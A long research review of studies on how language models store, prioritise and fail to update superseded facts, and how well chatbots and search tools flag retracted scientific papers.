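Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, tested the effect of training order at a realistic scale. They trained two models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text each, one in shuffled order and the other year by year. They then asked the models who held a position or won an award in a given year. The wrong options were mostly people who were the right answer for neighbouring years, so a model needed to know the period as well as the name. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance on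 2024, even though its data ran through 2024. The ordered model did best on the year just before its cutoff and lost some of its older knowledge. The two models performed about equally well on general tests of language and knowledge.

The researchers suggest that shuffled training favours older facts because web crawls repeat them more often. That would fit a model that follows the proportions in its training data, but they did not count the repetitions. The comparison is also imperfect because the shuffled model's text covered 2020 to 2024 and the ordered model's covered 2018 to 2025, which gave the ordered model an extra year of text that could contain the facts of 2024. That cannot be the whole explanation, because versions of the ordered model saved at the end of each year also peaked just before their own cutoffs. With two options to choose from, the ordered model picked the right answer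 for 2024 only about 58 percent of the time.

Zhao and Zhu examined the same trade-off in models with 110 to 682 million parameters. Their corpus described at least 25,000 invented people, each with 1,000 records from 2000 to 2024, in which employers changed often and birthdays never did. Models trained on dated records in shuffled order could answer for any year, while those trained in date order answered well for the latest period but lost what they had learned about earlier ones. In date order, neighbouring records of a person nearly always agree, so using the year barely reduces the loss. In shuffled order, contradictory records appear close together, and only the year distinguishes them.

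Training on records in date order also helps a model learn later changes to a fact faster. Zhao and Zhu trained each model on a single changed fact until the new value became more probable than the old one. The largest model needed a median of 118 steps after shuffled, undated training and 49 after ordered training. Larger models trained on shuffled data were also more confident in the old value, so the update had more to overturn. When the researchers shuffled the older records and kept only the recent ones in order, a small model kept its knowledge of the past and needed 16 to 44 percent fewer steps per update than one trained on fully shuffled data.

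Training a model on the new version last does not delete the old one. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B on altered versions of facts it had already learned, then tested it with several wordings of each question. The model gave only the altered answer for 29.1 percent of the facts, only the original for 12.2 percent, both for 37.2 percent, depending on the wording, and neither for the rest. It therefore still gave the original answer to at least one wording for almost half of the facts.

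A model's weights keep some record of when it learned a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in sequence. A simple classifier using the model's activations could distinguish facts in the first set from facts in the last with about 90 percent accuracy. But this signal mainly tracks the latest exposure. When the researchers trained the model on an early set again, the signal marked that set as the most recent. A superseded claim that appears again late in training would presumably look recent too, although none of the six sets contradicted another.

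### Coherent errors

One reason to hope that training favours true claims is that they fit together, whereas mistakes scatter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on mathematics. Each problem in the corpus appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another they all followed a single false rule, so that they were coherent with one another. Models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters trained on these corpora from scratch. The measure was the share of probability that a model gave to the correct solution:

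share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50 percent. When the errors were random, the largest of these models scored 59.0 percent, a modest preference for the truth, and the smaller ones showed none. When the errors followed a single false rule, no model showed a preference. The largest scored 49.3 percent on solutions of equal length, and models with up to 3.08 billion parameters scored between 49 and 51 percent in a follow-up. Consistent falsehoods also survived in Wikipedia paragraphs where each name was always replaced by the same other name, such as "France" by "Japan".

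Summing over all the wrong solutions avoids a flaw in the usual test, which compares the correct answer with only one wrong answer and so exaggerates the model's preference for the correct one. If half the solutions are wrong and the errors take ten forms, a model that reproduces frequencies gives each form a tenth of the wrong half. The correct answer then beats any one of them even if the model doesn't favour truth. By that test, the 86-million-parameter model seemed to prefer the correct answer in 87.4 percent of pairs. The variety of errors still affects what the model writes. It solved 52.8 percent of new problems when trained on random errors, compared with 35.5 percent when the errors followed one rule.

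Between two coherent systems, the model usually favoured the more frequent one. It favoured the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did.

Krestnikov's title refers to the idea that training compresses text and so discards errors that take more information to describe. Krestnikov withdrew this explanation after two experiments designed to show it turned out to measure the scattering instead. The main result also has an exception, because some coherent errors do end up less probable than the correct solution. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct, the correct solution kept 55.6 percent of the probability. Krestnikov does not know which property of a rule decides this.

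A superseded practice closely resembles the single false rule. The old dose is the same in every document that gives it, so probability isn't spread across many different answers. Textbooks, dosing tables and case reports from the period all agree on it. These results suggest that training will not filter out the old dose, and that the model will favor it where old documents outnumber new ones. The new dose may be at an even greater disadvantage than a correct solution in mathematics, because a model can work out the solution from other arithmetic in the corpus but can't infer a committee's latest decision from other medical text.

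The parallel is limited because the false rule applied to every problem of its type, whereas a dose is a single fact to memorise. Krestnikov also leaves open what happens when real bodies of knowledge compete. Not all false claims in a corpus resemble the rule, either. A misprint that occurs once is closer to a random error. A retracted finding may resemble the rule if later papers built on it, as they did for twenty years on the codeine report, or a random error if later papers contradicted it.

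### From small models to large ones

The calculation holds for a model of any size, but it assumes that nothing in the context separates the two versions. That assumption becomes less realistic as models grow, because a larger model can detect fainter signs of a document's age and origin. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Larger models might therefore distinguish old claims from new ones better than the proportions suggest.

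Fabre and colleagues found little sign of this in the range they could test. Among open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models in a family were more accurate for every year, but accuracy still fell for more recent years. These models are far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, and the controlled experiments left out the later training in following instructions and reasoning.

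There is less evidence linking real training text to the answers models give. Gracia found no sign that a legal model had picked up uncorrected errors from its training data. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) suggest that open models often name a former office-holder, even when they can also name the current one, because the older name is repeated frequently. They tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families.

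## Why a model can give the old answer while holding the new one

When a model names a former office-holder as the current one, it may lack the new fact because its training corpus rarely or never stated it. Or it may have stored both facts and still give the old one. In the first case, the model needs more training or retrieval, while in the second, a better question may be enough. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers need another way to tell them apart.

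### Facts that models store but cannot state

Models often fail to give facts that they hold. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the article up to the point where the fact appears and having it complete the statement. They tested recall with four questions asked without the article, two of them in reverse, such as who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but could not state directly.

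Other experiments have found similar results. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected a large share of the errors made by 16 open models. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), facts were written into a model one after another. Even when the model could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact, the sentence stating that fact kept about 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained when the fact was written in. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead.

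None of this shows what happens when an old and a new version of the same fact compete. Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change over time.

### A definition of conflict between stored facts

Hossain and colleagues designed a test for facts that do change. They call the failure parametric temporal conflict, "parametric" because both answers are in the model's parameters, or weights. A model shows it on a question if two conditions hold:

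P(old answer | question) > P(new answer | question)

P(new answer | question with a date cue) > P(old answer | question with a date cue)

The model must favour the old answer when the question has no date and the new one when it does. The formal definition requires a wide margin when the question has a date, but the study counts cases with any margin. The scores are log-probabilities averaged over the tokens of each name, so that long names are not at a disadvantage.

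A model that knows neither name will still score one of them higher, so some records could meet both conditions by luck. A filter therefore drops a record if the new name, with the date cue present, averages a log-probability below −3 per token, or about 5 percent. This threshold is low enough that a three-token name whose last two tokens are almost certain passes even if the model gives the first token a probability of 1 in 8,000. A name that passes is a plausible completion for the model but may still be far from the most likely one.

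The records come from Wikidata, an open database of structured facts. Hossain and colleagues extracted 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024. In each case, the old holder had served at least 180 days and the new one started within 60 days of the departure. In one record, the French presidency passes from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in May 2012. The undated question is "Who is the head of state of France?", and the dated one has the form "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?"

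This record also shows a weakness in the design. Hollande left office in 2017, so a model that ranks Sarkozy above Hollande is choosing between two former presidents, neither of whom is the correct answer to the undated question today. The 8,746 changes involve only 5,451 countries, companies, clubs and other bodies, so this situation is probably common. The researchers also set aside a sample of 200 records for a manual audit, but no one has finished checking them.

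### How often the stored new name loses

| Model | Old name preferred, all records | Records passing the filter | Conflicts among those | Date prefix recovers | Patching flips, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% | 72.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

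All four models preferred the old name in 53 to 54 percent of the records. Choosing between the two names at random would give about 50 percent, so this result may not show a bias towards outdated answers.

Conflicts between stored facts are much rarer. Among the records that passed the filter, the model had stored the new name but favoured the old one in 4 to 10 percent. Among unfiltered records where a model favoured the old name, the date cue reversed the preference in only about 5 percent for the smallest model and 14 percent for Llama. In the rest, the model may not have stored the new name, or may have stored it too weakly for a date to bring it out. On this evidence, conflict explains a minority of the old answers.

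This conflict is more common for prominent posts. Without the filter, Llama showed it on 23.5 percent of the changes of head of state, roughly three times its rate for coaches, chairpersons or heads of government. Its corpus probably contained enough about presidents and monarchs for it to store both names. The models also rarely showed conflicts on the same records. Of the 1,287 records where at least one model showed a conflict, all four did on only six.

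### What the date prefix measures

Hossain and colleagues tried to recover the new name by putting a short prefix such as "In 2013:" before the undated question. This switched the preference to the new name in 61 to 81 percent of the conflicts. The researchers had counted a record as a conflict only if a date cue reversed the preference, so this range is not the share of all outdated answers that a date corrects. If they had reused the cue from that definition, the recovery rate would have been 100 percent by construction.

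The two prompts differ only in wording. The definition uses "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?", and the recovery prompt uses "In 2013: Who is the head of state of France?" The 61 to 81 percent is therefore the share of conflicts in which the reversal still occurred when the wording changed. Telling the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, without naming a year, recovered only 15 to 42 percent.

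The result also depends on scoring two given names. When the models wrote their own answers to 32 to 87 held-out conflicts, the new name appeared in 1 to 15 percent of answers with the date prefix and in 0 to 21 percent without it. Many answers named nobody, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so an ordinary chatbot would answer more sensibly. Still, the study does not show that the date prefix gets a model to write the new name in its own answer.

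### Activation patching

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has its own activations, a list of numbers holding what the model has computed at that position so far. Activation patching copies these numbers from one run of the model into another to see what they contribute. Hossain and colleagues used it on the conflicts as follows:

1. Run the dated question and save the activations of its last token after one layer.
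2. Run the undated question and, at the same layer, replace the activations of its last token with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the new name now scores higher than the old one.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

Copying at the most effective layer changed the answer to the new name in 72 to 85 percent of conflicts. The most effective layers were all late in the network, and Llama's was the last. Copying in roughly the first 60 percent of the layers had almost no effect.

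The high flip rate is not very surprising, because the saved activations come from a run in which the new name wins by definition, and by the last layers the last token's activations nearly determine the next word. Copying them at a late layer mostly transfers an answer the model has already computed. The low rates in early layers are more informative, because they show that the date's influence reaches the end of the question only in the later part of the network.

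In a second experiment, the researchers added the average difference between dated and undated activations to the undated run. This recovered 29 to 62 percent of the conflicts, while a random change of the same size recovered 18 to 31 percent. The advantage was large in Qwen-2.5-7B (62 against 18 percent) and small in Mistral (29 against 24). Applying this correction only where needed would require detecting conflicts in advance, but a classifier trained to do so from the activations scored close to chance on bodies that were not in its training data.

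### How a year in the question selects an answer

Patching the last token shows when the date's influence arrives there, but not how it gets there. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, followed that influence through four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct answer is Real Madrid. With 2020, the answer is Juventus. They kept a fact only if the model answered correctly for at least two years with different answers, so the model held at least two versions of each fact.

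They first blocked attention, the mechanism by which one position in the text draws information from earlier ones. Blocking it between the player's name and the year damaged the answer when done in the early and middle layers. Blocking it between the last word, "for", and the year damaged the answer when done from the middle layers onward. Information about the year therefore reaches the answer by two routes, through the name and directly to the end of the prompt.

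Next they patched the name's last token, copying its activations from the run with one year into the run with another. Copying from the 2010 run into the 2020 run would raise Real Madrid's score, lower Juventus's, and hardly change the scores of his other clubs. This pattern held in all four models. A general "2010" signal, estimated from other people and teams, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. By the middle layers, then, the model's representation of a person is already specific to the year in the question.

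The effects of the two routes are roughly additive. Their sum was within 5 percent of the combined effect in three models and 7 percent below it in the fourth. The route through the name supplied 64 to 75 percent of the effect for political and other positions, and 20 to 46 percent for sports teams. These results come from one English dataset and one prompt format.

Niwa and colleagues chose facts on which the selection works, but the selection can also fail completely. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, trained small add-on sets of weights to store dated facts in a model with 3 billion parameters. They then asked what was true before and after each fact was updated. Neither version of their method got both answers right for any of the 62 pairs of questions. The same model answered 59 pairs correctly when the prompt contained the full dated history, so training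 a model on a fact does not by itself teach it when the fact applies.

### The year a model assumes

Most questions carry no date, but the model has to answer them as of some time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) infers that time from verb tense. It gives base models the words "In 1960 there", varies the year, and compares the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms outweigh the past ones is the model's implied current year. Across 13 models, it was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data, closer than an older estimate based on how well a model predicts texts of different dates.

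A second measure is to ask the model directly what year it is. Base versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave different years depending on the prompt. After being trained to follow instructions, they consistently said 2023, the year their pretraining data ends.

The year a model states and the year its verbs imply respond differently to correction. Researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters to expect the year in its system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's message. When given 351 different years, the model stated the right one 94.6 percent of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7 percent of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Among newer Gemma and Qwen models, the verbs followed the system prompt for at most 53 percent of the years. Fine-tuning on text in which every year was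 shifted moved the stated year by almost the same amount but the implied year only a little. Editing the weights could move either one, but no single edit moved both.

Chatbot developers often put today's date in the system prompt. These results suggest that the model can then state the date correctly while much of its language still belongs to the period of its training data. The study did not test whether a date in the system prompt changes which office-holder a model names. It tried two ways of inferring the model's current year from facts instead of verbs, but neither gave a clear result, possibly because the facts a model offers without a date come from different years.

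### Small changes in wording

If a date cue reliably selects among stored facts, small changes to it should not matter. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 18 open models with 2,003 past facts from Wikidata and 521,000 statements. For example, a model passes a comparison if it gives "Barack Obama" a higher probability after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998. The top five models passed 72 to 83 percent of these comparisons, but the most reliable model passed every comparison for only 6 percent of the facts.

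That standard is strict, since each fact comes with about 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, and the kinds of mistake are more informative. On facts where a model passed at least 95 percent of comparisons, 28 percent of the wrong dates it still ranked above a right one were far from the true period. For an eight-year presidency, "far" means at least eight years from its midpoint. In 38 percent of cases where a model made no mistakes on a fact with one form of date, such as a year, it made at least one with another form, such as a full date.

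In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) report that a Mistral-7B model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as Pakistan's prime minister in 1992 but gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. The six models they tested gave 40 to 49 percent fewer correct answers to questions about news events when the year was removed, so they still got more than half as many right with no date. Replacing the year with a phrase such as "5 years ago" reduced correct answers by 28 to 50 percent. The researchers calculated these phrases from the year each model gave as the current one, and all six models could do the subtraction, so a wrong idea of today's date doesn't explain the losses. Asking when someone held a post, instead of who held it at a given time, reduced correct answers by 47 to 68 percent.

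Moving the year from the end of the question to the front helped every model by 1 to 5 percent. This fits the route through the name that Niwa and colleagues found, because a model processes text from left to right and can only add a year to its representation of a name if the year comes first. They could not test the other order in natural English, so the link is a guess.

Both studies used models from 2024 and earlier and did not let them reason at length. Reasoning helps models recover many unchanging facts, so it may also help them match facts to dates.

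### From office-holders to scientific claims

Claims about who holds an office are the easiest superseded claims to study, because a post has one holder at a time and a known handover date, and almost all later texts agree on the successor. Hossain and colleagues excluded vacancies and shared posts, and describe the extension to other kinds of fact as plausible but untested.

Revised guidelines are a harder case. They have publication dates, but several organisations may issue advice on the same question, and a date cue can favour the new version only as strongly as later texts do. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* that answers to medical questions shifted irregularly between neighbouring guideline years. When a scientific consensus changes gradually, no single date separates the old answer from the new one, and either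 may be defensible during the transition.

Retractions fit the definition least well, because it compares the probabilities of an old and a new answer, and a retraction usually supplies no new answer. A date cue can't help either when the claim was never sound, as with the codeine report. The closest thing to a new answer is a statement of the paper's status, such as that *The Lancet* has retracted it, but that answers a different question from the claim. A model could store both, and they might never compete as answers to a question about codeine and breastfeeding.

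## Whether models know that a paper was retracted

Several groups have tested whether language models mention that a paper was retracted. A chatbot that presents a retracted paper without a warning may never have learned of the retraction, may have learned of it but not mentioned it, or may have had a search tool and not used it to check. Most tests record only whether a warning appeared, and the results vary greatly with the question asked.

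### Questions that do not mention retraction

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues chose articles whose problems were especially likely to appear in a model's training data. They started with 56,705 articles that the Retraction Watch database or Scopus listed as retracted or in doubt, took the 250 with the most attention in the news, Wikipedia and social media, and kept the 217 with a usable abstract. In September 2024 they sent each title and abstract 30 times to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to grade the research from one star to four ("world leading"), the scale Britain uses to assess its universities.

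Thelwall and colleagues searched the 6,510 reports for words such as "retract", "error" and "violation". No report mentioned a retraction or the problem that led to one. The average grade was between three and four stars for 73 percent of the articles. Another 27 articles averaged below 2.5 stars, mostly because the model judged them weak or unoriginal. The researchers concede that the model's knowledge of a retraction could have lowered those grades without appearing in the reports.

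The clearest result came by accident, when the team pasted in the retraction notice instead of the abstract for two further articles. GPT-4o mini gave these articles average grades of 1.01 and 1.13, so it graded papers much lower when the notice was in its input. The training cutoff explains little of its failure to flag the other articles, because only eight of the 217 first drew serious criticism after the cutoff.

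The high grades are weaker evidence than ChatGPT's failure to mention retractions. The 217 articles included some that journals had corrected, or retracted and then republished in a sound version, and a good grade for those may be fair. The prompt also asked about quality, not publication status. Thelwall told The Scientist (*ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*) that the team avoided asking directly about retraction "because that's not what a user would do". The experiment therefore shows what a user would see, but not whether ChatGPT could have identified a retraction if asked.

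The same team also extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. Of the 610 answers, 44 percent called the claim true, 10 percent called it consistent with research and 13 percent called it partly true, or two thirds in total. Only seven answers called a claim false. One claim the study singles out as demonstrably false is that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil given that name is accepted as a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

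The model was more careful with claims about public health. It never endorsed five of the claims, and three of those concerned COVID-19. For five other claims, its answers could depend on chance, as it rated each one true at least once and unproven or untrue at least once.

Some of the positive answers, which made up two thirds of the total, may be right, because other studies can support a claim from a retracted paper. Thelwall and colleagues left out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, which makes the remaining claims more doubtful. But they didn't test matching claims from sound papers, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-4o mini would endorse any plausible academic statement.

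### Questions with a retracted paper as the answer

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that…?" They put each question to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 3. The correct answer names the retracted paper, so the important point is whether it also includes a warning about the retraction.

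ChatGPT based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them (47 by another count in the same article). The article gives both 53 and 69 as the number of Grok 3's answers based on retracted papers, but only 69 is possible because it also reports that 59 of Grok's papers matched ChatGPT's. Grok mentioned the retraction in 32 of those answers. DeepSeek used one retracted paper and gave no warning.

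DeepSeek invented references in 82 of its answers and identified none of the 20 sound papers the researchers asked about, so its low number does not reflect caution. None of the three chatbots called a sound paper retracted.

ChatGPT warned in more than 60 percent of the cases where it used a retracted paper, while GPT-4o mini gave no warning in any of 6,510 reports. GPT-4o is a larger model, but the questions also differed, and a request to identify a study leads to its publication record, which shows its status. ChatGPT may also have searched the web, since its answers to one set of ten questions about sound papers included a link to every article. Its warnings therefore can't be treated as evidence that the model had stored knowledge of the retractions.

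### Asking outright

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall later gave three open models, working offline, the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers from the earlier set. The models had to say whether each paper was retracted, explain why and copy out the notice. All 161 retractions predate October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the papers as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B 19.

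Even when the models answered correctly, their explanations were often wrong. Gemma correctly identified a paper on near-ambient superconductivity as retracted but listed data fabrication as one of the reasons. The journal's notice instead cited inaccurate descriptions of the materials' origin, the measurements and the data processing. When the models gave a volume number, it was almost always wrong.

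Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI to measure how often the models wrongly labeled sound papers as retracted. They did so 55 times when given the full text, against 48,977 correct answers, and 28 times when given only the title and abstract. The full-text error rate was about 0.1 percent, excluding the nearly half of answers that were missing or in an unusable format. Some of the wrong answers were elaborate. One included a complete retraction notice for a sound mathematics article, and the notice named the wrong journal and listed papers the article had supposedly copied.

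The models were probably not inferring retractions from flaws in the papers. When Thelwall asked whether the articles contained clear methodological errors, all three models reported them in most articles, and Gemma did so in at least 97 percent of its answers for every journal. A model that inferred retraction from these errors would have labeled thousands of articles as retracted.

The prompt may have hidden some of what the models knew, because it told them to answer "from its title and abstract". When models answered no, they often explained that the supplied text contained no sign of a retraction, which suggests that they looked for clues in the abstract and did not try to recall anything. A differently worded prompt might therefore produce a higher figure than the 12 to 18 percent found with this one.

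### What the models' agreement indicates

The three models tended to recognise the same papers. If each had picked its papers independently, the expected number that all three would pick is

161 × (29/161) × (25/161) × (19/161) ≈ 0.5

The actual number was 14.

| Models that called the paper retracted | Papers observed | Papers expected if the answers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 0.5 |
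| Two | 9 | 9.3 |
| One | 13 | 52.9 |
| None | 125 | 98.3 |

Three companies built these models separately, so random guesses would not coincide like this. The models share much of their training text, because all developers collect the same public web pages. The simplest explanation is that some retractions received enough coverage for all three models to learn of them, while for 125 of the papers the answers showed no sign that the models had. This also fits the wrong explanations, since news stories and forum posts mention a famous paper's retraction far more often than they quote the journal's notice.

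The models might also agree because all three were given the same titles and abstracts. Any model might answer "retracted" for a paper proposing a disputed COVID-19 treatment, even if it had learned nothing about that paper. The low rate of false positives is only partial evidence against this, since Thelwall did not choose the MDPI articles for controversy or press coverage. A fairer comparison would use sound papers that had been in the news as much as the retracted ones.

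Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthesiologist, has more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Konradin Metze and colleagues tested in April 2025 whether 21 chatbots could identify the retracted papers in a list of 132 references. The list contained Boldt's 50 most cited retracted papers, his 50 most cited sound papers, and 32 papers by other researchers called J. Boldt.

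On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's sound papers, but only about 4.5 percent of papers by others with his name. Part of what they had learned or found was evidently that Boldt's work is suspect, rather than which papers the journals had retracted. At these rates, at least about 30 percent of the references a typical chatbot flagged were sound.

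When the researchers repeated the test with seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers were hedged, for example by saying that a paper was "worth double-checking". Metze considers such answers useless in practice. Unlike a confident wrong answer, though, they at least send the reader to the journal's page.

### Tools that can search

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. Three of them, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, are made for research. The test used 15 retracted papers, ten of them the most cited and five the most recently retracted. For each paper, the researchers asked for

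1. an overview of the topic, using only keywords,
2. relevant articles on the topic, using the same keywords,
3. a summary of the paper, by title and authors,
4. whether the paper was retracted,
5. why it was retracted.

In the first two questions, a tool lost the point if it cited the retracted paper without a warning. The table shows the number of papers with five right answers and the number with an unflagged citation in the overviews. The last column counts the remaining papers, where the tool failed only after it had received the paper's title.

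| Tool | All five right | Unflagged in overviews | Failed only on the named paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 9 |

A tool that omitted the retracted paper from an overview scored a point whether it had rejected the paper or never found it. Copilot did best on the overviews but poorly when it had the title, so its omissions probably had little to do with knowing about the retractions. The fifth question also reveals the answer to the fourth. On the other hand, the scoring was strict and counted "heavily criticized" as wrong. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little, but the gap between the research tools and the general ones is large.

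Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on fixed databases that do not keep up with retractions. A test by *MIT Technology Review* supports this. Its article, excerpted by beSpacific, reports that Consensus cited 18 retracted papers without a warning, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5. After Consensus added retraction data, its number fell to 5.

The magazine took its questions from an earlier study by Tianshu Gu and colleagues, who had tested GPT-4o on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to the magazine's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues, however, say the study found unacknowledged use of retracted work in more than 70 percent of prompts. Five out of 21 is 24 percent, so either the two accounts use different measures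 or one of them is wrong.

Whether a search tool flags a retraction also depends on how its source marks it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay turned the title of a well-known retracted paper on mentorship in science into a question and put it to a range of search tools. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction. So did the "deep research" modes of OpenAI and Gemini, because they found the notice on the open web. Undermind summarised the paper without a warning, but it flagged another retracted paper whose title in the database began with "RETRACTED".

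Thelwall's offline models behaved in the same way. When given the full texts of the three MDPI articles with "RETRACTED:" in their titles, they recognised the retractions in eight of nine answers. Together with the two notices that GPT-4o mini graded by accident, this suggests that models usually take account of a retraction when the text they are given states it.

### Separating ignorance from silence

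No study has had one model, offline, both grade a set of papers and say whether they were retracted. The closest comparison is between Thelwall's two experiments, since the 161 papers in one come from the 217 in the other. GPT-4o mini mentioned none of the retractions when grading, and the three open models recognised 12 to 18 percent when asked. If GPT-4o mini knew about a similar share, it was unaware of most of the retractions, and the grading task did not bring out the rest. But nobody asked GPT-4o mini directly, and the open models are different systems.

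A model that fails to identify a paper as retracted when asked directly may still have stored that fact. Earlier experiments found that models often fail to state facts that other questions bring out, and Thelwall raises the possibility that a model might store a retraction without a usable link to the paper's title and abstract. Reasoning helps models recall many other kinds of stored facts, but DeepSeek R1, which Thelwall included for its reasoning, recognised the fewest papers. For less famous papers, it is more likely that the model never learned of the retraction, because for most of the retracted papers in the corpus peS2o, no document in the corpus mentions the retraction.

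When a chatbot with web access does not warn that a paper was retracted, it may not have searched, it may have found a copy without the retraction notice, or it may have found the notice and left it out. Labenbacher and colleagues say that their analysis cannot determine which happened. Logs of the searches and retrieved pages would resolve this, but none of these studies reports them.

A model that has learned of a retraction but doesn't mention it may need only a better prompt, while a model that has not learned of it needs an automatic lookup. Labenbacher and colleagues favour checking the finished answer because they believe that retracted information cannot be removed from a trained model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tests that assumption.

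### Newer models

Almost all of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. They should not be assumed to apply to the models of late 2026, which are much stronger and search the web more readily. No published study appears to have tested those models on retracted papers.

The most recent evidence is two examples from McIntosh and Agrawal's *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (2026). In October 2026, they asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell University food researcher, as "the most directly relevant" and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. Asked for a trustworthy article on how the protein TIGIT regulates the immune response, it recommended a 2015 paper that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data.

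Both retractions were more than two years old, so recency is an unlikely explanation for the failure. McIntosh and Agrawal do not state which model answered or whether it searched the web, and two examples cannot show how often this happens. The examples do show that ChatGPT could still fail this way in the autumn of 2026.

Data for a better test of models from early 2026 are available in *retraction*, a dataset that HoangHa posted on the sharing site Hugging Face. It contains answers from GPT-5.2, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro and several open models to questions about retracted and sound papers. Most of the models have 4,775 answers each, nearly all without web search. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered both with and without search, a comparison that the published studies lack. The dataset's description gives no scores, but each record includes the paper's true status, so anyone could calculate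 them.

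## Changed medical evidence, revised guidelines and withdrawn drugs

Children who keep getting urinary tract infections sometimes take antibiotics for months to prevent more. Cochrane has reviewed the trials of this treatment several times. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) quote a version they date to 2011, which called for large, well-designed trials to find out whether the treatment works. The verdict changed from "not enough information" to "supported" with the newest version, *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children*. In it, Williams and Craig (2019) concluded that long-term antibiotics may prevent some repeat infections, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against the growth of resistant bacteria.

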